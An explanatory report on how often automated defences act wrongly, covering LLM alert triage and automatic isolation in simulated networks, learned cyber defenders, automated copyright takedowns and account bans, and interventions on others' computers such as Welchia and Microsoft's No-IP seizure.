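The simulated company has 200 employees with 343 computers, plus 166 servers, and produces about 415,000 log events a day. Canale planted 26 types of attack, such as stolen login sessions and insiders copying data. The logs also contain harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. The containment test covered a day and a half and included 73 attacks. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model classified each alert as malicious, benign or in need of review.

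Canale fed these verdicts into a simulator with three response policies. Under the first, a person reviewed every alert after a random delay that reflected working hours. Under the second, software isolated the account or machine at once if the model was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed the alert if the model called it benign, and left all other alerts to a person. The third policy raised the cut-off for isolation to 95%.

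Human review contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. The automatic system with the 80% cut-off contained 17, in a median of 8.9 minutes, and reduced human reviews from 76 a day to six. It took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, such as isolating an engineer who was working on an incident. With the 95% cut-off, it took 14 actions a day, 1.3 of them against harmless activity.

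Automation missed more attacks mainly because the model closed alerts about them. The detection software had raised alerts for only 39 of the 73 attacks, so no policy could have contained the other 34. In the triage test described earlier, which used the same run, the model's closures eliminated 12 to 17 of those 39 detections (31% to 44%), about equal to the difference in missed attacks between the two policies.

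The evidence that automation also makes more errors of commission is weaker. Canale describes the human reviewers only by their delay and doesn't count their mistakes, although real analysts would sometimes isolate a harmless machine too. The sample is also small. Over a day and a half, the system took 24 actions at the 80% cut-off, three of them wrongful, and 21 at the 95% cut-off, two of them wrongful. Three errors in 24 actions are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 32%.

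The cut-offs also rely on the model's stated confidence, which was a poor guide to whether its verdicts were correct. Canale measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always stating 50% would score 0.25. The smaller Gemini model scored 0.25 and Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Some small models that Canale trained for the task stated 90% confidence in every answer, so all their malicious verdicts would trigger an isolation at the 80% cut-off and none would at the 95% cut-off.

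The medians also overstate the difference in speed, because each covers only the attacks that the policy contained. After 28.7 minutes, human review had contained about 16 attacks and automation at most 17, so automation's lead lasted roughly half an hour. Even ignoring automation's wrongful actions, containing 17 attacks early is better than containing 32 late only if the extra delay destroys almost half of the benefit of containment. Whether it does depends on how fast the attack is, as in the earlier calculation about waiting for a review.

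Canale worked alone and used simulated logs for the containment test. Canale doesn't name the model tested, and another model could make a quite different mix of errors.

### Letting fixed rules decide first

To miss fewer attacks while still filtering out false alarms, Canale built a version in which fixed rules limited which alerts the model could close. The rules sent rare and severe signals, such as a program escaping from its sandbox, straight to analysts, along with any alert that had a combined risk score of 0.9 or more. The model could close a remaining alert only if it was at least 90% confident that the alert was benign.

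Canale ran this version on three simulated periods with 209 attacks, of which the detection software found 127. The rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's verdict, leaving 25 for the model to decide. Gemini 4 dismissed none of them and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

The rules were only partly responsible for this result. Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open. Canale had also improved the detection software so that it treated accounts and machines linked to a suspicious one as suspicious too, and one attack therefore usually raised several alerts. In one of the three periods, Gemini 4 kept an alert open for 37% of all attacks with the old detection software and 67% with the new, with the same number of false alarms. When the limits on what the model could close were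 removed and the new detection software was kept, Gemini 4 missed only four more attacks across all three periods.

The perfect record didn't last, either. In three more periods that Canale generated after settling the design, Gemini 4 erased four of the 23 attacks that depended on it. Detection was a larger weakness, and limits on closing alerts can't help with an attack that never raises one. In the original three periods, the software found 88% of attacks of the types for which Canale had tuned its rules, but only 17% of the others.

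Canale did not repeat the containment test with this version. The results show how to reduce one source of omissions, but not whether automatic containment would then do better than human review.

### How a defender learns from costs

Another way to build an automated defender is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error. It starts by acting almost at random in a simulated network. At each step it receives one penalty for the machines the attacker controls and another for the machines it has itself switched off or disconnected. Over millions of steps, it shifts toward actions that tend to lower the total penalty. It learns to behave as if it had an action threshold, although nobody sets one, and that threshold depends on the relative size of the two penalties.

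A badly chosen reward can therefore build in the wrong threshold. Canale used this method to train a small model to sort alerts. When an alert was a false alarm, the model earned 1 point for closing it and nothing for sending it to a person. When the attack was real, the model lost 1 point for closing the alert and earned half a point for sending it to a person. If the probability of attack is p, closing the alert earns 1 − 2p on average, and sending it to a person earns 0.5p. Closing earns more whenever p is below 40%, so the reward favours closing an alert that has a 39% chance of being a real attack, which few security teams would want.

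Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had never seen. Afterwards it closed 57% to 86% of them, depending on the run. The reward is a plausible cause, but Canale doesn't consider it proven. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times as large reduced the share from 57% to 43% in one run and slightly increased it in another.

### Learned defenders on a practice network

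*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* tested AI defenders on real software. The researchers trained them in a simulator, then moved them to a network of 37 virtual machines at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated tool called Lore attacked the network for two hours at a time. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could switch off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

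An outside party rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The payroll server's ratings were 2, 5 and 5. At every step, the defender lost 7 points (2 + 5) if the attacker had taken over the server, 5 if the defender had switched it off, and 2.5 if the defender had blocked its outside traffic. With these penalties, switching the server off is worthwhile only if the attacker would otherwise have a more than 5/7 chance, or about 71%, of taking it over. Blocking its traffic, if that would stop the attack, is worthwhile when that chance is above about 36%.

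The researchers trained one defender on perfect alerts. They trained another in a simulation where 1% of the alerts were false and the software missed 1% of the attacker's steps. They compared both with a simple program that acted on every alert, and with five people experienced in analysing logs, who had the same two actions available. The table gives the average penalties with simulated staff at work, for the attacker that headed straight for the payroll server and the one that roamed the network.

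| Defender | Direct attacker: damage | Direct attacker: disruption by the defence | Roaming attacker: damage | Roaming attacker: disruption by the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Acts on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 2,050 | 10,107 |
| Learned from perfect alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 1,815 | 12,456 |
| Learned from imperfect alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 3,032 | 5,565 |
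| People | 2,141 | 815 | 1,806 | 1,069 |

Every defender reduced the damage from the attack, but the disruption they caused varied widely. The defender trained on perfect alerts was more disruptive than the program that acted on every alert, because it also acted on machines connected to the one that raised the alert. Its training included no false alarms, so it had not learned to discount any alerts. Training on alerts with a few errors cut the disruption by more than half against both attackers, but allowed somewhat more damage.

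Against the direct attacker, the human defenders caused 1.1 points of disruption for every point of damage they prevented, while the better of the two learned defenders caused 3.4. Against the roaming attacker, the figures were 0.12 and 0.7. Even the human defenders did slightly worse than no defence against the direct attacker, which took over few valuable machines.

Three people faced the direct attacker and two faced the roaming one, so their averages are rough. They also had better information, because they could read the alerts on a dashboard, while the automated defenders received a simplified version in which the researchers had translated most types of alert into a step of an attack. The people's advantage may therefore come as much from better information as from their judgement.

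The automated defenders were very sensitive to false alerts. In trials without an attacker, the chance of a false report at any one check averaged 1.7% for each kind of attack step. With simulated staff at work, it rose to 3.3%, which would mean about eight false reports of each kind in two hours. When the defenders faced the direct attacker, adding the staff raised the total penalty by 80% for the defender trained on imperfect alerts and roughly doubled it for the other two automated defenders.

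For those two, the attack also did more damage. The researchers suggest that Lore gained time while the defenders dealt with false alerts, because each defender could take only one action per check. If so, errors of commission were causing errors of omission.

### A second opinion before acting

In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) designed their system to prevent wrongful actions. Their defender first estimates from old logs which kinds of event cause which others, and uses this to map the steps it is permitted to take. After an alert, it must gather evidence before it can take a countermeasure.

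Two learned policies then evaluate each step. The first is rewarded most for stopping a threat and penalized for needless disruption. The second is rewarded most for opposing a disruptive action that the evidence doesn't justify and penalized for letting one through. If the two disagree strongly, the system hands the case to a person.

In tests on CICIoT2023, a public collection of recorded traffic from internet-connected devices, the system had a false-positive rate of 1.8%, compared with 8.4%, 9.7% and 11.2% for three existing detectors. It caught 96.1% of attacks with a precision of 99.7%.

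The system reached that precision only because attacks were so common in the test. The three figures imply that about 86% of the test records were attacks. If one record in 100 were an attack, the same system's precision would be about 35%, and at one in 10,000 it would be about 0.5%. Its false-positive rate of 1.8% is clearly lower than the other detectors' rates, but still far too high for isolating machines automatically on an ordinary network.

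The traffic was also recorded, so the system's actions could not cut off anyone's access or change what an attacker did. The 1.8% therefore measures how often the system misjudges harmless traffic, not how much harm its responses would do.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding a check that can veto disruptive actions never increases the rate of wrongful ones. This holds however poor the check is, because it can only block actions. It can also block justified actions, and the proof sets no limit on how many attacks the defence would then fail to stop.

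### Agents that configure a commercial defence

An AI agent can also control a defence indirectly, by choosing a security product's settings. Prinos and Brush (2026) tested this in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, using Microsoft Defender on a laboratory network of eight machines. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells NodeZero, the automated attack tool they used, so they have a commercial interest in evidence that defences need testing.

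After each simulated attack, a language-model agent read the results and changed Defender's settings before NodeZero attacked again. One agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other used a small security model from Cisco. Both usually settled on the same three protections. Defender's own automatic response, which is on by default, stayed on throughout.

The agents' choices made little visible difference. Blocking rules that the agents had switched on accounted for 1.8% of recorded blocks in the tests with Claude and 0.7% in the tests with Cisco's model. Defender's automatic containment accounted for the rest. The agents' shares are probably too low, because Defender reports such a rule at most once an hour for each running program. Still, judging the agents by the total number of blocks would have credited them with blocks that Defender made automatically.

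One rule was meant to stop programs from stealing stored passwords. It fired 55 times during the tests, mostly on ordinary parts of Windows, while NodeZero made 370 attempts to steal credentials. The rule may therefore have been blocking legitimate activity while also missing attacks. The laboratory had no staff to notice if a wrongful block broke something, and the experiment accounted for disruption only through an assumed penalty for changing each setting.

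Defender contained essentially only the account that NodeZero used to get in, and left alone the administrators' accounts that NodeZero used later. In Enriquez's lab, by contrast, Defender disabled every account. Both networks were small and both attacks were staged, but Defender's main error was one of omission in the first test and commission in the second.

### Why simulated rates don't carry over to live networks

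The largest difference is the number of attacks. Canale's company suffered about 49 a day, which is unrealistically many for 200 people. The 80% cut-off led to about 14 justified isolations and two wrongful ones a day, a precision of 88%. If attacks were 100 times rarer, or about one every two days, there would be about 0.14 justified isolations a day. Harmless activity would not change, so there would still be about two wrongful isolations a day, and precision would fall to about 7%. To match the 99% precision that Microsoft reports from real networks, the system could make only one wrongful isolation in about two years.

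Simulated logs are also unusually complete. Canale's simulator records every layer of the network and normally supplies the information linking a person to a laptop or a login. Canale also ran the detection software on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, collected when a team of testers had posed as attackers. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the software raised only one correct alert. This test was harder than most companies would set because it used only one type of log, but it shows how much the good results depended on combining several types.

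People and machines on a real network also react to what a defence does. In the cyber-range study, simulated staff turned machines back on after the defender shut them down, until the researchers removed this ability. An early version of the blocking action also cut a machine off from the monitoring system, so the defender stopped receiving alerts from the machine it had judged suspicious. Some commands never arrived because a queue was full. Lore malfunctioned for several rounds, and the researchers attributed its poor results to good defence. They discovered the fault only when they compared the defenders with taking no defensive action.

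A commercial product can also change between tests. On 18 May 2026, before either agent had changed any settings, Prinos and Brush recorded 111 actions that Defender blocked because they came from a contained account. Two days later, with the same settings on the same network, they recorded 991. Alerts left over from earlier attacks may explain part of the increase, because the counts fell to 2 and 71 once the researchers started clearing old alerts between tests. A live network is never cleared this way, so an error rate measured there one week may not hold the next.

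## How often do automated takedowns remove lawful material?

Far more information is public about takedowns than about isolated servers. Copyright owners, brands and social media companies use software to find material they want removed, and several platforms publish how often they act and how often people object. YouTube handled 2.5 billion automated copyright claims in 2025. But these reports rarely give the share of removals that were wrong, and readers can easily mistake other figures for that share.

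### From a match to a removal

An automated takedown usually starts with software that flags material. The software may compare a video with a library of known songs and films, or use a trained model to estimate whether a photo shows child abuse. The flag leads to a notice to another company or, if the platform runs the software itself, an internal order. The recipient, which may be the platform, a website's host, or the registrar through which the site rents its domain name, then complies. The person affected may be able to appeal.

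A takedown can remove lawful material even when the software identifies the work correctly. Recognising a song doesn't establish whether the uploader has a licence for it or whether the person claiming it owns it. The company may also remove more than the notice specifies, and appeals correct only the mistakes that someone contests.

YouTube's Content ID system compares uploads with reference copies supplied by approved rightsholders. When it finds a match, it blocks the video, gives the rightsholder its advertising revenue or just tracks its audience, depending on what the rightsholder has chosen. Rightsholders took the revenue in over 90% of claims in 2025, so fewer than 250 million claims blocked or tracked a video. A wrongful claim is therefore usually milder than a takedown, because the uploader loses income but the video stays online.

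### What YouTube's dispute figures show

According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the year's 2,502,941,368 claims, or 0.51%. They won 67.42% of those disputes. Uploaders who lost and then appealed won 75% of the time.

Content ID's error rate can't be read directly from how many claims are disputed, because some uploaders accept wrongful claims and others dispute correct ones. The 67% success rate for disputes probably overstates the error rate, since uploaders are more likely to dispute a claim when they have a good case. If 67% of all claims were wrong, there would have been about 1.7 billion wrongful claims in a year, and far more uploaders would presumably have objected.

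Uploaders won about 8.7 million disputes, or 0.35% of all claims. If all of those claims were wrong, the error rate is at least roughly 0.35%. The more wrongful claims uploaders left undisputed, the higher the rate.

| Share of wrongful claims that uploaders dispute and win | Wrongful claims in 2025 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 million | 0.35% |
| Half | 17 million | 0.7% |
| One in 10 | 87 million | 3.5% |
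| One in 50 | 433 million | 17% |

The figures don't give a useful maximum. Nobody contested 99.5% of the claims, so YouTube's data contain no evidence about whether those were right.

Even the minimum is uncertain. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers late 2023, explains that uploaders win when the claimant releases the claim or doesn't respond in time. Some claimants who don't respond may have had a valid claim that wasn't worth defending. Courts decide almost none of these cases. In 2025, only 10,698 claims reached the stage where the rightsholder must sue or drop the claim, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

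Uploaders have several reasons to let a wrongful claim stand. YouTube gives the claimant up to 30 days to answer a dispute and seven days to answer an appeal (*Dispute a Content ID claim*). If the claimant rejects the appeal and files a valid formal removal request, the uploader loses the video and receives a copyright strike, a penalty against the whole channel. Someone whose holiday video earns nothing has little reason to take that risk. EFF, a digital rights group, adds that users lack the time and money to lobby YouTube for improvements and can't protest by leaving, because no other site is comparable. But most people who have used a hit song without permission know they did, which would also keep disputes rare.

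Any copyright owner can request a removal through YouTube's public web form. Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals made through the form, about 20 times the rate for Content ID. They may object more because the form's requests are more often invalid, or because losing a video hurts more than losing its revenue. YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of these requests probably came from people falsely claiming to own the copyright. That figure is more informative about errors than the dispute rate because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining, although it covers only one kind of error.

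Manual copyright claims are not obviously better than automated ones. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual Content ID claims and 0.54% of automated ones.

### Checking the claims directly

Checking a sample of takedown requests can catch errors that uploaders never contested. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample of automated copyright notices, drawn from more than 108 million requests made over six months, most of them to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material clearly did not match the copyrighted work. In 28.4%, the researchers had at least one question about whether the request was valid.

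The 4.2% is a reasonable minimum for the error rate in that sample. The 28.4% includes badly formatted notices and possible fair use (the US rule that allows some copying without permission), so it is not an estimate of the error rate. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected that news reports had applied the figure to all takedown requests, although most of the notices had gone to one company. The notices also overwhelmingly targeted well-known piracy sites, so even the mistaken ones may have removed little lawful speech.

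In *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, Karaganis told TorrentFreak that people who send notices make even more mistakes on average than software does. Karaganis objected to automation because it produces too many notices for anybody to review properly. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that Google Search processed over five billion removal requests in 2025, up from 250,000 fifteen years earlier. At the 2016 study's rate, about 210 million of those would name the wrong material. Many of the requests were harmless, however, because they named pages that Google had never listed.

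A newer audit, *Out of Tune*, tested Content ID itself. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos that only they could see and recorded which ones the system flagged. It flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have flagged.

The first figure is a false-positive rate, so the share of wrong claims depends on the mix of uploads. If half of all uploads contained music that somebody could rightly claim, 45% of the flags would be wrong. If 90% did, about 8% would be. The true share is probably lower than this calculation suggests, because many ordinary videos contain nothing resembling a reference copy and would never trigger a claim. Still, given the audit, it is hard to believe that uploaders successfully dispute most wrongful claims.

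Bechtold and colleagues consider the matching technology advanced and attribute the wrongful flags mainly to copyright trolls, who abuse the system for money. They also found that Content ID ignored regional differences in copyright protection and protected major record labels' music more effectively than independent labels' music, an imbalance they attribute mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system. A better matching algorithm would therefore do little to reduce these errors, and YouTube would instead have to check who owns the rights.

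### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish figures on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. Platforms must also enter a statement of reasons in a public database each time they act against a user's material. A common template for the reports took effect in July 2025. The Commission says the template makes it easy to compare, for example, how many moderation decisions each platform made about scams.

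Comparing error rates is harder, partly because platforms differ in what they call automated. If software flags a post and a moderator confirms the removal, one platform may count it as automated and another may not. The first platform's error rate is then lower because its moderators caught some of the software's mistakes. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, cite earlier research which found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported a great deal of fully automated moderation but described the actions as not fully automated in their database entries.

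Trujillo and colleagues compared the first standardised reports from eight large platforms with the 630 million statements those platforms had entered in the database for the second half of 2025. All eight had problems with their data. X entered almost nothing for the first 56 days, and half of its statements arrived more than a month after the decision. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days, while LinkedIn and Snapchat had almost no delay. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. These faults are a reason not to read much into small differences between platforms' published error rates, though they don't prove that any of those rates is wrong.

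The published figures also answer different questions, as the following examples show. Only some come from reports that the Act requires.

| Source | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2025 | 0.51% disputed | All Content ID claims |
| YouTube, 2025 | 67% won by uploaders | Disputed claims |
| Platforms under the Act, since it took effect | 30% reversed | Decisions that users appealed to the platform |
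| Meta, third quarter of 2025 | About 10% wrong | Everything removed from Facebook and Instagram |
| Meta, third quarter of 2025 | Under 0.1% wrongly removed | Everything posted on Facebook and Instagram |

The 30% reversal rate comes from the European Commission, which counted 165 million appealed decisions. Platforms reversed about 50 million of them, which would have stood if nobody had complained. Like YouTube's success rate, the 30% covers only decisions that people thought worth appealing, so it doesn't mean that 30% of all removals were wrong.

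In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimates the precision of its removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten is a mistake. It removed less than 1% of everything posted, so wrongful removals amount to less than about 0.1% of posts. The chance that any one post is wrongly removed is therefore small, but users posted "hundreds of billions" of items in the quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion would be 200 million.

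These figures cover removals by people as well as software, and Meta checks its own decisions. They can also change suddenly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that a bug caused false positives to more than double briefly in late 2025, another case of one fault causing many errors at once.

Meta's precision is also a poor measure of how much lawful material it removes. Meta counts a removal as correct if the post broke its rules, which forbid much legal material, such as most images of adult nudity. Removing a lawful nude photograph therefore counts as a success, much as Anthropic doesn't count blocking a professional tester as a false positive. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU to enforce their own terms.

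### How a complaint about one page took down itch.io

In December 2024, the entire site of Itch.io, a marketplace for independent video games, went offline after a complaint about one page. Its founder, Leaf Corcoran, wrote in a post reproduced by Aftermath that a user seemed to have made a fan page for *Funko Fusion*, a game based on the toy company Funko's figurines. The page had screenshots and links to the official site. BrandShield, a firm that searches the web for misuse of Funko's brand, flagged it as phishing, an attempt to trick visitors into handing over passwords or money.

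According to TechPowerUp, BrandShield sent its request to both itch.io and the site's registrar, iwantmyname. Itch.io removed the page and emailed a confirmation, but apparently nobody read it. Corcoran thinks the registrar's automated system then disabled the domain. The site was down for about eight hours, until someone at iwantmyname dealt with itch.io's messages on the morning of 9 December.

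The parties disagreed about who was to blame. Kerr (2024) reported that itch.io called the phishing report "bogus" and BrandShield's software "trash", and complained that the registrar had ignored its response. Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn't their fault itch.io was taken offline* reports that both companies blamed the registrar. BrandShield told GamesRadar+ that it had asked for the removal of one address, not the whole site. It also said that its AI only detects possible threats, and that its security staff and lawyers decide what to do about them.

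If that is right, the AI did not order the takedown, and a human review failed to stop a doubtful report. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* argues that the page seemed to be neither fraud nor phishing, and that the label may have helped persuade the registrar to disable the whole domain. This is plausible, because a registrar has good reason to act quickly on phishing when victims may be losing money, whereas a dispute over a fan page can wait.

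The registrar controls a site's domain name but not its contents, so it could only disable all of itch.io or do nothing. The reported page was already gone by the time the registrar acted, so disabling the domain prevented no harm, even if BrandShield had been right about the page. Every developer on the site lost sales. The registrar could have avoided the error by checking whether the page still existed, which takes a few seconds.

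### Wrongful bans on Facebook and Instagram

In 2025 many people complained that Meta had banned them from Facebook or Instagram by mistake, often for supposedly breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, and over 36,000 people signed a petition. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes four cases.

| Person | Reason that Meta gave | Time until Meta restored the account |
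|---|---|---|
| Yassmine Boussihmed, a Dutch shop owner | Account integrity | About four months, after the BBC asked Meta about it |
| "Lucia", a 21-year-old in Texas | Child sexual exploitation | Just over two weeks, about seven hours after the BBC raised the case |
| Duncan Edmonstone, a cancer patient in England | Cybersecurity | 12 days |
| "Ryan", a former teacher in London | Child sexual exploitation | About two months, followed by another ban |

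Meta did not tell any of the banned users which post had broken its rules. Lucia suspected a photo of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Many of those who complained believed that AI had banned them and rejected their appeals. Meta didn't comment on that, though Instagram describes AI as central to its review process. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed Ryan's ban in June and upheld it. Meta apologised in July and restored his account, then banned him again within hours of the BBC's questions.

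Meta acknowledged a problem with wrongful bans of Facebook groups but denied a wider one. In July 2025 it said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and images involving children. Schneider (2025) reported in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts* that Meta changed its guidelines the same month to let it disable an account for liking or saving child abuse material. A like or save can be accidental, so it is weaker evidence than an upload. The change could therefore produce more mistakes, but it came too late to explain Ryan's ban in May.

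These complaints don't give an error rate, because nobody outside Meta knows how many bans were justified. The rate could be quite low. According to The Wire (2026), Meta said it removed four million accounts worldwide in a year as part of its work against child exploitation. If 1% of those removals were mistakes, Meta would have wrongly removed 40,000 accounts.

As with an isolated server, slow reversal raises the action threshold. Suppose a wrongful ban does 1 unit of harm a day, and a justified one prevents 100 units in total. If Meta corrects mistakes within a day, it should ban an account when the chance that the ban is justified is above about 1%. If correction takes two months, that threshold rises to about 38%. Even a quick reversal doesn't remove all the harm when the accusation is child abuse. Ryan feared a visit from the police. A children's nurse in California, whose case appears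 in a television report collected by the AI Incident Database, called the accusation "vile".

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, first considered account bans in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). It received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had wrongly banned them over child exploitation or rejected their appeals within moments. The Board concluded that an appeal is not effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". It asked platforms to let users explain themselves in writing and to prioritize human review in borderline cases. According to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta welcomed the decision and promised to review the recommendations.

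The Board also criticised the lack of a penalty between mild and drastic. Instagram can stop a user from broadcasting live, which many users never do, or permanently disable the account. The Board suggested stopping the user from posting for a set time instead. That would protect other people while Meta checks the case, and the user would keep their photos and messages if Meta turned out to be wrong.

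### The harm of leaving material up

The account at the centre of the Board's decision shows the opposite error. Its owner, who had more than 70,000 followers, twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta reviewed the posts only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board agreed with the permanent ban but criticised the delay, which had exposed her to an "intolerable risk". It noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

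In July 2026 a BBC investigation found that Instagram had run paid advertisements for child sexual abuse material in India. The OECD's *Instagram's AI Fails to Block Child Abuse Ads in India* (2026) attributes this to a failure of the platform's AI-driven checks. A stricter system would have caught more of the ads, but would presumably also have banned more people like Lucia and Ryan.

Slow removal does less serious harm in copyright cases, but it can still be expensive. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* reports that unauthorised copies on YouTube had drawn more than 250 million views. Over 200,000 people had watched Disney's new *Lilo & Stitch* there around the time of its release. Removing the film a month later would have recovered little of the lost income.

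People could not do this work alone. Spending one minute on each of YouTube's 2.5 billion claims would take about 42 million hours a year, or more than 20,000 full-time reviewers. Meta sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the last quarter of 2025. Meta also removed 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before any user had reported them. If it had waited for complaints, many of them would have stayed up until somebody lost money.

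Newer models may make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Meta says recent language models were better than its existing software and human reviewers at detecting scammers posing as celebrities in one test. It plans to move more of its moderation to such models over the next few years and keep human reviewers for the most sensitive and difficult cases. Its announcement gives no error rates for the test. Recognising a fake celebrity is also probably easier than deciding whether a holiday photo sexualises a child.

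## What happens when a defence acts on other people's computers?

When a defender enters or alters someone else's computer to stop an attack, a mistake may break a machine the defender knows nothing about, and the defender may never find out. By contrast, a web host that takes down the wrong site can usually restore it.

### Whose computer is it?

Attackers often work through hijacked machines. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* describes a network of more than 200,000 home routers, cameras, video recorders and similar devices controlled by hackers at a Beijing company. If the hackers used one of these devices to attack a firm, the address in the firm's logs would belong to an innocent household.

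Schneier (2026) writes in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* that his own computer could look like the source of an attack without being one, and that even if it were the source, somebody else might be controlling it. A defender can therefore find the right machine and still hit a victim. Suppose a defender correctly identifies the attacking machine 95% of the time, and three in four of those machines belong to other victims. Its precision, as usually measured, is 95%, but only about 24% of its counter-hacks reach the attacker's own property.

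Better tracing doesn't fully solve this. *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back* is an essay by a consultant whose firm spent about 11 years testing governments' defences by breaking into them. It calls an IP address "a lease on a machine" that somebody else may be renting or have stolen. The firm had months and a large budget for tracing attackers, and the consultant still didn't think the results were good enough to justify striking back.

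The defender also can't see what else the machine does. A company can look up what its own server is for before isolating it. But when someone else's router is hijacked, the defender sees only the attack traffic, and the router might also be carrying a clinic's phone calls.

Finally, the owner hasn't agreed to any of this and won't know whom to call if the machine stops working, so the outage lasts until somebody works out the cause.

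### A worm that removed another worm

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. A second worm, Welchia, which used no AI, entered computers through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch.

Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia brought web services on 50,000 US Navy computers almost to a standstill and clogged email and shared drives. Welchia had no Blaster infection to remove from this network, because the Navy's antivirus software already recognised Blaster, but the Navy now had to clean up Welchia.

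The Navy had the patch and was about to install it, but was testing it first because earlier patches had caused problems. A Navy captain later said he wished they had installed it two days sooner, so the Navy's caution was partly responsible for the outage. But the Navy had at least weighed the risk for its own network, and Welchia overrode that decision.

The harm came from the traffic Welchia produced. The Navy's computers did lack the patch, so a count of false positives would have shown no error. Nobody could recall the worm, and weeks later it slowed communications at the US State Department "to a crawl", according to a spokeswoman quoted in InternetNews' *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*.

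Security researchers had been debating whether defensive worms could ever be a good idea. In *Re*, a post to a security mailing list, Weaver (2003) cited a report that three quarters of the Navy's network was unusable and called it "the final nail in the coffin" for such worms.

### Microsoft and the No-IP domains

No-IP is a company that gives a fixed web address to computers whose IP address keeps changing, such as home security cameras. In June 2014, Microsoft obtained a court order that gave it control of 23 of No-IP's domains, because criminals were using addresses there to manage hijacked Windows computers. The operation didn't involve AI, and Microsoft didn't enter anyone's machine, but it did take over a service that millions of other people's machines depended on.

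Microsoft planned to block about 18,000 criminal addresses and let all other traffic through. But according to EFF, nearly five million legitimate addresses stopped working, apparently because Microsoft's servers couldn't handle the load. EFF calculates that the seizure was 99.6% overbroad.

That percentage compares addresses, so it doesn't show whether the harm exceeded the benefit. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports Microsoft's claim that criminals had used the service to attack more than 7.4 million Windows users. Stopping them could have justified a short interruption for others, but cutting off legitimate users by accident is much harder to justify because it added nothing to the protection.

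Techdirt's *Microsoft Insists That No-IP 'Outage' Was Due To A 'Technical Error'* (2014) reports that Microsoft described the interruption the next day as a temporary technical error that was already over. Microsoft began returning the domains after two days, but the last users came back online only after nearly a week. No-IP (2014) put the number of innocent customers affected at 1.8 million. They included a man who used the service to watch over his elderly father by camera and a student whose newly published app stopped working and collected bad reviews.

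A judge had approved the seizure after hearing only from Microsoft, which suggested that the domains might have no innocent users. Microsoft argued that secrecy was needed because the criminals would otherwise move elsewhere. EFF replies that this was a reason to keep the plan from the criminals, but not from No-IP, which could have corrected the mistake. No-IP said its own staff would have cut off the criminals if Microsoft had asked. Microsoft later accepted that No-IP's owner had not been knowingly involved.

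### Why the FBI's removals went better

The FBI has altered thousands of strangers' computers with no reported damage. It had court approval each time, and the US Justice Department doesn't describe any of these operations as using AI.

| Operation | Machines | What the FBI did | Testing beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web shells, 2021 | Hundreds of email servers | Copied and deleted one hacking group's remote-control files | None announced |
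| PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 | About 4,258 US computers and networks | Deleted spying software | The FBI and its partners tested the commands |
| Hijacked routers, announced April 2026 | Routers in more than 23 states | Restored safe settings and closed the intruders' way in | Extensive tests on the affected hardware and software |

According to the Justice Department, each web shell had a unique location on its server, so the FBI could send a command that deleted only that file. This narrow scope limited errors of commission but allowed errors of omission, because the FBI didn't patch the underlying flaw or look for other malware, and a server could remain open to attack after the clean-up.

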